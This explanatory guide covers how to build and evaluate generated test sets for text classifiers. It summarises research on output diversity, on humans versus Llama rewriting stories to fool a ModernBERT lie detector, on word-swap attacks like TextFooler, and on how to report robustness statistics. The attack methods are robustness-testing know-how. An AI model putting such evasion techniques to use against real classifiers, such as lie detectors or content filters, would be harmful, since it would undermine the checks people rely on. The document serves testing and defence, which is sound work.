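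Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures. They built sequences of datasets that varied in one respect: the number of categories, how evenly the texts were spread among them, or how different the categories were. They then checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. On Wikipedia sentences, with topics as the categories, the average correlation with the correct order was 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which first builds a network from the embeddings, and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean embedding distance did worse than both, and its results varied with the embedding model. Su and colleagues advise against using it, although it is the most popular of these measures.

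The embedding also has to capture the kind of difference the tester wants to measure. When Su and colleagues used a writing-style embedding, the measures could no longer detect variety of topic. A topic embedding will probably place all four "clean" reviews close together, so none of these scores can replace a count of failure types. To get that count, someone has to sort the confirmed failures by construction. The tester can then apply the same formula, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of failures of type i. If 90 of 100 failures involve "never" and two other constructions account for five each, the effective number of types is 1.5, not 3.

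### Why models repeat themselves

Asked to name a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile". Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, report this example and trace such repetition to the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token. They define two quantities. Let V be the set of all valid answers to a request and Y the model's answer. Then

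validity = P(Y ∈ V) and diversity = e^H / |V|,

where H is the entropy of the model's choices among the valid answers only. Suppose that a model asked for a random US state always names a real one, but chooses evenly among just five. Its validity is 1 and its diversity is 5/50, or 0.1.

Raising a set's diversity tends to lower its validity, and vice versa, partly because models don't reliably rank valid tokens above invalid ones. In one experiment, researchers took an unfinished text, tried many possible next tokens, let the model complete each version in the most probable way, and had a judge model rate the results. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the model's ranking. Sampling from only the top few tokens therefore loses valid options, while sampling from more of them also lets in invalid ones. The researchers call this ranking problem a failure of order calibration.

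The other cause, a failure of shape calibration, is that models give nearly all the probability to a few valid tokens and spread the rest over a long tail, where invalid tokens are each unlikely but together have a significant probability. This limits diversity even if every valid token ranks above every invalid one. If a step has two valid tokens and the probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next, making invalid tokens very rare requires a large factor. The first token then gets almost all the probability, and the second is hardly ever chosen. The model effectively uses one of the two options at each step, so after ten such steps it uses about one in 2¹⁰ of the valid texts, or 0.1%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result under simplified conditions.

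These problems appeared across 14 models, and larger models ranked tokens only slightly better. For open-ended text, the evidence depends on the judge model's assessment of validity. But the researchers also used tasks with a known set of valid answers, such as naming a state. On those tasks, one small model ranked all the valid tokens first but still chose some far more often than others. A model can therefore repeat itself even if the tester hasn't trained it with reinforcement learning, though such training can narrow its output further, as the "invisible" questions showed.

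### Different models, similar answers

Switching to another model may not increase diversity much. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per request from each. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that using several models may not provide true diversity.

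Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers lack a fair baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of randomly paired responses, 0.1 to 0.2, but answers to the same request share a topic and format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 61.2% of all pairs were above 0.8, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

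Neither study shows whether people would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of what they received. Their labels for the ideas in each model response, which don't rely on embeddings, show that most responses on at least one topic shared the same idea. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river, though time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics.

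The high baseline also affects the Vendi score. If four texts express four different ideas but each pair has a similarity of 0.7, one eigenvalue is 0.775, the other three are each 0.075, and the score is 2.2 instead of 4. A raw Vendi score is therefore not a count of ideas. It is more informative when compared with the score of an equally large set that people wrote from the same description.

### Temperature and nucleus sampling

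The simplest way to increase diversity is to make the generator's choices more random. A model computes a score zᵢ for each token i and chooses it with a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). Raising the temperature T makes unlikely tokens more likely, including invalid ones. To limit this, nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps only the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and min-p sampling keeps those whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

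Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned each method for the greatest diversity at a validity of at least 0.8. They compared the results with an "oracle" that chose just the first two tokens of each text from tokens already labelled valid.

| Method | Embedding diversity (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature alone | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.25 | 0.86 |
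| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Oracle for two tokens | 0.40 | 0.69 |

Nucleus sampling did no better than temperature alone. Results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of the middle methods is uncertain. Higher temperature may also change the wording more than the ideas, as Tevet and Berant concluded from experiments with GPT-2-era models. In those experiments, measures of diversity in wording followed the temperature closely. A tester can raise the temperature moderately, but should expect new phrasings more than new types of failure.

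### Changing the request

Asking the model to be original has a similar limitation. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five reworded prompts on 12 topics and 15 models. The strongest prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the average effective rank of each model's responses, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, from 17.4 to 28.9. Among the responses that a labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of unclassifiable responses roughly doubled. In a test set, such responses may well be texts without a clear label.

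Asking for several answers at once looks more promising. In the same study, 132 of the 750 responses about time listed several metaphors, although the prompt had asked for only one. The 750 responses contained 37 different comparisons, 26 of which appeared only in these lists. The effective number of comparisons was 1.9 among responses that gave a single metaphor and 6.2 among all responses. This may be because a model writes the fifth item of a list with the first four in its context, whereas five separate requests all start from the same prompt. Five of the 15 models wrote most of the lists, so part of the difference may come from those models rather than the format. A tester can ask for ten reviews per request, each expressing the complaint in a different way.

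Random seed words vary the starting point of each request. The program draws a few words from a dictionary or from real reviews, and the generator has to use them. The oracle result supports this idea indirectly, since choosing just the first two tokens more freely made the complete texts more varied. SynthEval similarly began each sentence with five words from a real film review. However, a required word such as "umbrella" mainly changes the topic and may produce an unnatural sentence. Required openings can also change the syntax, but the tester should exclude ones like "Unfortunately" that reveal the label.

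A grid of attributes gives the tester more control. The program lists the values of each attribute and requests a few texts for each combination, as in the specification for the negation test. Generators seem to need this kind of direction, since the earlier prompts without examples or topics produced repetitive output. In *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, Inoshita (2026) had a small Llama model write texts from a class label alone, and the texts' embeddings formed one or two very dense clusters. Giving the model example texts and a profile of a specific group of texts produced several clusters, which is better but still patchy coverage.

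The attributes should be ones that might affect whether the classifier fails. If the subject makes no difference to the classifier, the 60 combinations in the negation grid test only 12 different things, five times each. The repetition makes the results for each construction more reliable but doesn't add failure types. Replacing the five subjects with five ways of arranging the sentence might well find more types of failure.

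### Several generators and near-duplicates

Using several generators takes little extra work if the tester already has access to them. In Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline data, the average effective rank was 17.4 for one model's responses and 43.7 for the responses of all 15 together. Some of that increase comes from size alone, because the pool contained 750 responses and each model contributed only 50. A fair trial would compare 300 texts from one generator with 100 from each of three, and count the failure types each set exposes. Models from different families are the better choice, but their answers are similar enough to suggest that a third or fourth generator will usually add less than a better grid.

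Near-duplicates can be rejected after they are generated. One generation method in Inoshita's study rejected a new text if its embedding similarity was above 0.85 to another text in the same batch or above 0.90 to an existing text. The remaining texts still formed dense clusters. Lower thresholds would also reject texts with different ideas, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that many pairs of such texts have a similarity above 0.8. The right threshold also depends on the embedding model.

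A near-duplicate may be valuable in a classifier test. "The room was clean" and "The room was not clean" are almost the same text but need different labels, like any seed and its counterfactual. A sensible filter deletes exact copies automatically and compares other texts only if they have the same expected label and construction. A person should read a sample of the rejected texts to check whether the similarity threshold is discarding new ideas.

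### Searching for novelty

A search that rewards novelty tries to fill gaps in a set while it is still growing. Hong and colleagues' novelty reward requires training the generator, but quality-diversity search, which comes from evolutionary computation, can work with prompts alone. Friedman and Dieng describe its usual measure of diversity, which divides the space of possible results into bins and counts how many the search has filled. Applied to a classifier, one version works like this:

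1. The tester defines the bins, for example one for each combination of construction and sentence structure.
2. The program picks a test from a filled bin and asks the generator to rewrite it for an empty one.
3. A judge model checks that the new text has its expected label and belongs in the intended bin.
4. The target classifier labels the text.
5. The program stores the text if the bin is empty, or if the classifier gives the wrong label a higher probability than it did for the text already there.

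Finding the same kind of failure again doesn't help the search, because each bin holds only one test. Unlike with a plain grid, each new text starts from one the classifier already handles poorly.

The bins limit what the search can find. Friedman and Dieng note that someone has to choose their size. If the bins are too broad, different failures compete for one place, and if they are too narrow, trivial variations fill many of them. The method also can't reward a construction that has no bin, so the tester should add an "other" bin and read the tests that collect there. A person must also check the labels of the final set.

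### What training results say about tests

Much of the evidence on diversity comes from research on training data, which aims to produce a better classifier. Inoshita compared 11 ways of adding texts to a training set, using seven datasets and five runs for each combination. The study measured macro F1, a score that gives every class equal weight. The generated texts came from models with about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

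The share of unique texts in the added data did not predict macro F1: the average correlation was −0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance. One of the best methods, EmbSMOTE, added only copies of real training texts, and about 40% of its additions were repeats. But vocabulary breadth, measured as the number of different words divided by the total, had a correlation of +0.51 with macro F1. The first result therefore counts only against one crude measure of diversity. Generation had a small advantage on one dataset when only 500 or 1,000 training texts were available.

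These findings don't transfer directly to testing. Copying a rare class's texts can help in training because it gives that class more weight, whereas a classifier gives the same answer to every copy of a test. A single unusual sentence in the training data will hardly change a classifier's average score, but in a test it may reveal an unknown failure. The warning about labels does apply to testing. Inoshita attributes the poor results of generated texts largely to examples that no longer belonged to their intended class, and such examples would also produce false failures in a test.

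Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring a test set when they trained classifiers on part of either the TestAug set or the template set, then measured the remaining failures on held-out tests from both. For sentiment, where TestAug had improved the wording most, its advantage over templates was 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points. For inference, where the wording had hardly improved, the advantage was about 7 points for two classifiers and 0.3 for the third. The results varied a lot between runs, and the comparison favored TestAug because some of the held-out tests were its own. Even so, the results give no sign that sets with lower Self-BLEU are more useful.

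A tester can check usefulness more directly by drawing a random half of the set and counting the confirmed failure types in it. If the half contains nearly all the types in the full set, more texts from the same prompts will probably reveal few new types, however different their wording. If many types appear only once in the full set, others are probably still missing, and generating more texts is worthwhile. An error rate measured on related texts is also less precise than one measured on the same number of independent texts, so the tester should record which prompt, seed and grid combination produced each text.

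## Whether generated attacks resemble those people write

A generated set can expose many types of failure and still miss the ones a person would find. Passing such a set should reassure a developer worried about human attackers only if people attack in ways similar to the generator's. The most direct way to find out whether they do is to have people and a model attack the same classifier under the same rules.

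### People and Llama against a lie detector

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The target was ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, which they trained to tell true personal stories from invented ones. One group of people had written the true stories about events from their own lives, and a second group had made up stories from short summaries of those events. The classifier correctly labeled about 78% of the 505 test stories.

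Each attacker received one story with the classifier's label and confidence, and had to rewrite it so that the label changed. The rewrite had to keep the meaning, read naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. Attackers had up to ten tries and saw the new label and confidence after each one. The researchers recruited 330 people, and gave 330 stories to Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, with the same instructions. After exclusions, 223 human attacks and 278 model attacks remained.

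| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as truths | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that passed as lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| All successful attacks | 52.5% | 54.0% |
| Classifier's accuracy after the attacks | 48% | 46% |
| Classifier's AUC after the attacks | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Llama and people had similar total numbers of successful attacks, but their results differed between true stories and lies. Llama made only 5 of 118 true stories pass as lies, while people succeeded about half the time. A tester who had used only Llama on the true stories would have concluded that the classifier almost never mistakes an honest person for a liar under attack. On lies, Llama's attacks were much more effective than people's, so the same tester would have overestimated how often people could fool the classifier. Llama's success rates were therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on what people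 could do.

### What AUC adds to accuracy

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a classifier ranks texts, whatever cut-off it uses to assign labels. If s(x) is the classifier's probability that story x is true, then

AUC = P(s(true story) > s(invented story))

for one randomly chosen story of each kind, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose two true stories score 0.95 and 0.90, and two invented ones score 0.10 and 0.05. One attacker raises the invented stories to 0.70 and 0.65 but can't change the true ones' scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, accuracy falls to 50%, but every true story still scores higher than every invented one, so AUC stays at 1. A second attacker raises one invented story from 0.10 to 0.70 and lowers one true story from 0.90 to 0.30. Accuracy is again 50%, but one of the four pairs is in the wrong order, so AUC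 is 0.75.

Llama resembled the first attacker and people resembled the second, which is why the AUCs differed so much even though accuracy was nearly equal. A higher cut-off would catch some of Llama's rewritten lies, but it would not stop the attack, because each attacker stopped rewriting only when the label changed and would have kept going if the cut-off had been higher.

Attackers received only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, so its AUC on those stories was 1 before any attack. People lowered it to 0.59, and the language model lowered it to 0.77. The usual summary of the experiment understates both drops because it uses a starting AUC of 0.86, which comes from the full test set.

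### Why generic edits work in one direction

Pfründer and colleagues measured how 30 text features changed between each story and its rewrite. One was a score based on reality monitoring, the theory that memories of real events contain more sensory and contextual detail. The score adds the percentages of words about perception, time, place and emotion, then subtracts the percentage about thinking.

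| Average change in the text | People, lie to truth | People, truth to lie | Llama, lie to truth | Llama, truth to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality-monitoring score | +0.81 | −2.96 | +2.26 | +2.57 |
| Words about thinking (percentage points) | −0.91 | +1.93 | −1.36 | −2.32 |
| School grade needed to read the text | +4.03 | +1.95 | +7.13 | +8.95 |

People moved the first two features in opposite directions depending on the goal. Llama moved them in the same direction regardless of the goal, and made every story much harder to read. Its rewrite of an invented story about breakfast with a niece describes the pair "savoring the treat" and hoping to "create lasting memories". If the classifier associates such changes with truth, they will make both invented and true stories look more truthful.

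To see how much of this came from rewriting alone, the researchers asked Llama to paraphrase the stories, using a prompt that didn't mention lies or a classifier. In a single try, 35.4% of the lies passed as truths and 0.8% of the truths passed as lies. With the adversarial instructions, the first try succeeded on 53.8% of the lies and 0.0% of the truths. Paraphrasing alone therefore achieved about two-thirds of Llama's first-try success rate on lies. Testers who rewrite whole texts should run the same control, because otherwise they can mistake a classifier's weakness to paraphrase for the success of a clever attack.

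The classifier may also have been reacting to text that reads like a model's. Simple classifiers using the 30 features could tell Llama's rewrites from the originals 99% to 100% of the time, compared with 70% to 77% for people's rewrites. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) found that model-written texts lie closer together in embedding space than human ones, so generated attacks may also be less varied. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) notes that toxicity classifiers learn from human writing and that model output often falls outside the range of that writing. Failures on model-written text matter if users write with chatbots, as many now do, but they are weak evidence of how a classifier handles text that people write themselves.

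Pfründer and colleagues suspect that training Llama to be helpful and honest left it without a usable representation of how lies sound. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a model without such training. Llama also received no examples of successful human attacks, and such examples might have taught it to write less polished text.

### How far the result reaches

Unlike in most classifier tests, readers here can't check whether a rewrite has kept its label, because the label depends on whether the writer lived through the event, and people detect lies only slightly better than chance. The researchers instead checked meaning by asking 349 other people to rate from 1 to 5 how realistically each text followed from a summary of the original story. Originals averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and people's rewrites 3.15.

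The researchers then removed the 70 lowest-rated human attacks, stopping when the human average was no longer clearly below that of the originals. They removed none of Llama's for changed meaning, although they had already dropped 52 for being too short. Because this rule compares averages, it doesn't establish that each remaining rewrite is faithful. It also removed people's worst rewrites while leaving Llama's in. Still, people evidently strayed from the original more often, so human attacks need label checks as much as generated ones do.

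The comparison with people used only Llama, an open model, and none of the leading models of 2026. The team had also tried two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, but chose Llama because it was the strongest overall. All three shifted the classifier's confidence much more on lies than on truths. On true stories, however, Qwen 3 lowered the classifier's confidence by 17 points on average and Llama by only 10. A generator chosen for its overall strength can therefore be weaker than another on a particular label.

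The attacks also targeted only one classifier, which had learned a narrow version of the task. On four other collections of truths and lies, it was right only 51% to 59% of the time. People may therefore have used the live feedback to find quirks of this dataset rather than general signs of lying.

An earlier experiment on the same stories shows that an attack's success also depends on its intended reader. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) had GPT-4-turbo rewrite lies to fool either people or a classifier. Classifier accuracy fell to 51% on rewrites aimed at classifiers, but was 63% to 78% on those aimed at people. A prompt that asks for text that "sounds true" may therefore produce a weaker test than one that describes the classifier. The experiment did not alter the true stories, so it could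 not have revealed the asymmetry that Pfründer and colleagues found.

### When both may change only single words

People do less well when the rules suit a program. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a RoBERTa sentiment classifier by replacing single words in IMDB film reviews. The workers saw the classifier's response after each change. The researchers then ran four automated attacks on the same 170 reviews, and other people judged the sentiment of the altered reviews. SememePSO, the only one of the four attacks not mentioned earlier, uses replacements that share basic units of meaning with the original words.

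| Attacker | Reviews that fooled the classifier | Of those, kept their sentiment | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Fast Alzantot | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives a validity-corrected success rate of about 28% for people and 92% for TextFooler. As in the LBA experiment, the length of the reviews probably helped the automated attacks keep their labels. Pfründer and colleagues say this study found that human changes stayed valid more often, but the study's figures show the opposite. People's advantage was that they used far fewer queries. The query counts cover only successful attacks that kept their sentiment, and they leave out the queries used to highlight influential words for the workers, but the gap is far too large for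 these omissions to explain.

People also chose different replacement words than automated attacks did. In one review, people changed "dullest movies" to "simplest movies", while TextFooler changed it to "neatest movies". *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) analysed the attacks that had kept their sentiment. People's replacements were typically about half as common as the original words, while TextFooler's were about one-twelfth as common. People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of every automated attack except Fast Alzantot, and people replaced words that carry sentiment somewhat more often. Training a classifier to treat rare words as suspect might therefore protect it against TextFooler but do little against attacks written by people.

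### Training a generator on recorded human attacks

If generated attacks differ from human ones, a generator could learn from human examples. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, using two datasets that people had written in rounds, each against a stronger classifier. The first was Adversarial NLI, in which people write hypotheses that an inference classifier gets wrong. Its first round has 16,900 examples. The second was a hate speech dataset from Dynabench, a platform for collecting attacks on live models. It has about 10,000 examples per round.

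The generator was T5, an older model about as capable as the BERT classifier under test. In direct imitation, T5 learns to write an attack from the premise and the intended label. The other method adds a small classifier that checks the text as T5 writes it and steers each new word toward the intended label. This mostly recombines old attacks. From one sentence about Nassau County's growing population and another about the Crystal Mountain resort, it produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

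Sinha and colleagues judged each method by adding its output to BERT's training data and then testing BERT on attacks written by people, including those from later rounds. The figures are accuracy on Adversarial NLI, where random guessing scores about 33%.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data and human attacks from round 1 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus TextFooler's attacks | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
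| The same, plus BERT-Attack's attacks | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| The same, plus direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| The same, plus imitation with label steering | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Imitation raised accuracy on the later human attacks by 7 to 11 points. The word-swapping attacks lowered it by 4 to 5 points on round 2 and raised it by only 1 to 2 on round 3. When the same two methods imitated ordinary inference data, accuracy on the later rounds never exceeded 34%, so most of the benefit came from the human attacks. About 1,000 human attacks were enough for direct imitation to help on both later rounds, but 500 were not.

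The hate speech results are much weaker. Label steering raised AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 on one later round and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the other, but both gains are within the variation between runs. Direct imitation slightly lowered AUC on both rounds.

The usual measures of attack quality did not predict which attacks would be useful as training data. TextFooler had the highest success rate, and 51% of its labels were correct, compared with 39% for direct imitation and 78% for label steering. Direct imitation still gave far better protection. But it would be useless as a test set, even if its attacks looked human, because 61% of its labels were wrong.

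No one tested the improved classifiers against new attackers, who might have adapted to them. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) did run such a test, on systems that answer questions about a passage. Training on generated imitations of human attacks halved the rate at which new crowdworkers could fool the system, from 17.6% to 8.8%. Adding 1.5 million more generated questions gave almost the same scores on recorded attacks, but live attackers succeeded 12.3% of the time. Tests on recorded attacks may therefore miss differences that appear when people can respond to the system they are attacking.

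### Checking a generated set against held-back human attacks

A team can make a small comparison of this kind for its own classifier:

1. Recruit people who have not seen the generated tests. Give them and the generator the same task, feedback and number of tries.
2. Limit how many attacks each person contributes. The question-answering study allowed 50 per person and averaged the error rates of individuals, so that a few prolific attackers could not decide the result.
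3. Put both sets of attacks through the same blind labelling, shuffled together.
4. Compare error rates separately for each expected label.
5. Sort the confirmed failures by type, and list the types that only one source found.

The human attacks must stay out of the generator's prompts and the classifier's training data until the comparison is finished. They can't come from a loop like AdaTest's, in which a person steers the generator, because the resulting tests are partly human and partly generated. For a content filter, the human attacks could also come from real traffic.

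The last step might give the invented results below for the hotel classifier. All the reviews are negative, and the classifier called them positive.

| Failure type | Human attacks | Generated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Negated praise | 14 | 52 |
| Praise that the guest then withdraws | 6 | 21 |
| Sarcasm | 17 | 0 |
| Complaint implied by events | 11 | 2 |
| Praise quoted from someone else | 0 | 9 |

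The generator found more failures than the recruits did, but none involved sarcasm, which accounts for over a third of the failures the recruits found. The team should add sarcasm to its specification and generate tests for it. It should also keep the tests that contain quoted praise if their labels are correct and a guest might plausibly write such a review, since a type of attack that no recruit thought of can still occur in use.

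A large gap in success rates shows up in few attempts. If people succeed on 52% of attempts and the generator on 4%, 20 attempts each will give about ten successes for people and one for the generator. Reliably telling 50% from 40% takes nearly 400 attempts per source. The sample size that matters for failure types is the number of confirmed human failures. A type that makes up 5% of them has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 60, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. At the exclusion and success rates in the lie-detection experiment, collecting 60 failures would take about 170 participants and roughly £670 in pay.

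Paid recruits are only a stand-in for real adversaries, who may have more time and a stronger motive. Real adversaries can also use language models, for instance by having a model rewrite a lie and then editing the result by hand. A team that expects such attackers should add a third group, made up of people who work with a model, and compare it with the other two.

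## Computing and reporting a robustness result

Papers usually sum up a robustness test in one percentage, but the same texts and answers can give very different percentages, depending on which cases the tester counts and what they divide by.

### Three rates and their denominators

Suppose that a classifier was right about N seeds. Rewrites changed its answer for A of them, and V of those A rewrites kept their label. Then

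attack success rate = A / N, and

validity-corrected success rate = V / N.

Zhou and colleagues calculate the corrected rate this way, except that they count a rewrite as valid if its score for preserved meaning reaches a threshold. Both rates exclude texts that the classifier misclassified before the attack.

The error rate on the generated set doesn't require seeds. If readers agreed on a label for G generated texts, and the classifier gave a different label to E of them,

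error rate = E / G.

This rate also counts missed changes of meaning, which the two success rates ignore.

Many papers report accuracy after the attack instead of attack success rate. This accuracy is measured over all the test texts, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, which corresponds to an attack success rate of (90.9 − 13.6)/90.9, or 85%.

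### A worked audit

Suppose a classifier that labels hotel reviews positive or negative gets 1,000 of them right. A generator rewrites each of these 1,000 reviews once, without feedback from the classifier, and the classifier's answer changes for 400 of the rewrites. The attack success rate is 40%.

Annotators label a random 100 of those 400 and find that 30 kept their original label. If the rest are similar, about 120 of the 400 are real errors, and the validity-corrected success rate is 12%. In the other 280 or so, the true label changed, so the classifier was right to change its answer.

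The annotators also label a random 100 of the 600 rewrites for which the classifier's answer stayed the same. The true label has changed in 10 of them, which suggests about 60 further errors among the 600.

| | Label kept | Label changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 120 (wrong) | 280 (right) | 400 |
| Answer unchanged | 540 (right) | 60 (wrong) | 600 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

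The classifier is wrong on about 180 of the 1,000 rewrites. Its error rate is 18%, less than half the attack success rate.

Each audit covered only 100 texts, so these figures need intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval for small samples. If a share p of n audited texts kept their label, the interval's two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

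where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 30 out of 100, this gives 22% to 40%. Multiplying by 0.4, the share of answers that changed, puts the corrected success rate between about 9% and 16%. The error rate depends on both audits, and its interval is roughly 13% to 23%.

The textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would have given 21% to 39% for the first audit, which is close to the Wilson interval. It does worse with small counts. If a classifier passes all 20 sarcasm tests, the textbook interval for its failure rate is 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 16%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 texts.

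The calculation assumes that the audited texts are a random sample of each group and that the annotators' labels are right. If a judge model did the audit, the team would also have to correct for its known errors, as explained earlier. The calculation also assumes that every rewrite has a clear label, since ambiguous texts should not count toward the error rate. Finally, it assumes that there are only two labels. With a third, such as "neutral", some of the 280 changed answers might be wrong too.

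The corrected success rate of 12% also depends on the generator. Among the 660 rewrites that kept their label, the classifier was wrong on 120, or 18%. If a better generator had always kept the label and the classifier's error rate had stayed at 18%, the corrected success rate would have risen from 12% to 18%, although the classifier was no worse. The corrected success rate is therefore useful for comparing generators, but the error rate among valid rewrites is better for judging a classifier.

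The report also has to state which texts an interval describes. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and explains that the two need different calculations. The interval of 9% to 16% describes these 1,000 seeds. A claim about other reviews from the same source, rewritten by the same generator, would also have to allow for the choice of seeds. This adds very little uncertainty with 1,000 seeds, but can add a lot with 50.

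### Many rewrites of the same seed

A team with only 50 seeds could ask for 20 rewrites of each and still have 1,000 texts. But a classifier that misreads one rewrite of a sarcastic review will probably misread others, so the later rewrites add less evidence. The within-seed correlation, ρ, measures this effect. It is 0 if two rewrites of the same seed are no more likely to have the same outcome than two unrelated texts, and 1 if all rewrites of a seed have the same outcome. For n texts with m rewrites per seed, the effective sample size is

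n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, the 1,000 texts give about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 149, independent texts. An error rate of 18% then has a margin of about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for 1,000 independent texts. More rewrites per seed would barely reduce this margin, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of seeds divided by ρ, which here is 167.

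| Seeds | Rewrites of each | Total texts | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 114 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 163 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The correlation varies widely between tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of about 0.74 for a small model's answers to variants of the same mathematics template, but about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed 250 mathematics questions, each written in ten languages. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28.

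Ignoring the correlation can make a confidence interval far too narrow. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 mathematics problems and calculated a model's score on them. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

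The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds the correlations within each group to the ordinary formula. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that calculates it. But the method needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu used a related method that resamples whole templates, and with ten templates the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. When all the programming tasks came from a single project, the intervals never contained the true score, because one group contains no information about differences between groups.

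Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from a separate pilot and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time for the mathematics problems that shared templates. A tester can estimate ρ from an earlier version of the classifier's results. Tests that share a template or a prompt can also be correlated, so the number of groups isn't always the number of seeds. Miller suggests reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

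### Tries and queries

Some attacks count a seed as a success if any of several rewrites fools the classifier. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this is a different quantity from the success rate of a single try. If each try on a seed succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

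If each try independently succeeds with probability p = 0.05, the chance that at least one of K = 20 tries succeeds is 64%. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, the winning method had 392 tries at each goal and the losing method had one.

Testers can't calculate the 20-try success rate from the average single-try rate alone. If each try has a 10% chance of success on half the seeds and no chance on the rest, the average is still 5%, but 20 tries succeed on only 44% of the seeds. Testers should therefore record the outcome of every try and report both rates.

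An attack that uses feedback also has a query budget, the number of times it may query the classifier for each seed. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) tested different search procedures on the same BERT classifier of business reviews. The figures are historical, but they show how many more queries a higher success rate can require. All three searches in the table used the same synonym dictionary and constraints.

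| Search procedure | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words in order of influence, as TextFooler does | 54.3% | 238 |
| Keep the eight best partial rewrites at each step | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Evolve a population of 60 rewrites | 74.9% | 28,971 |

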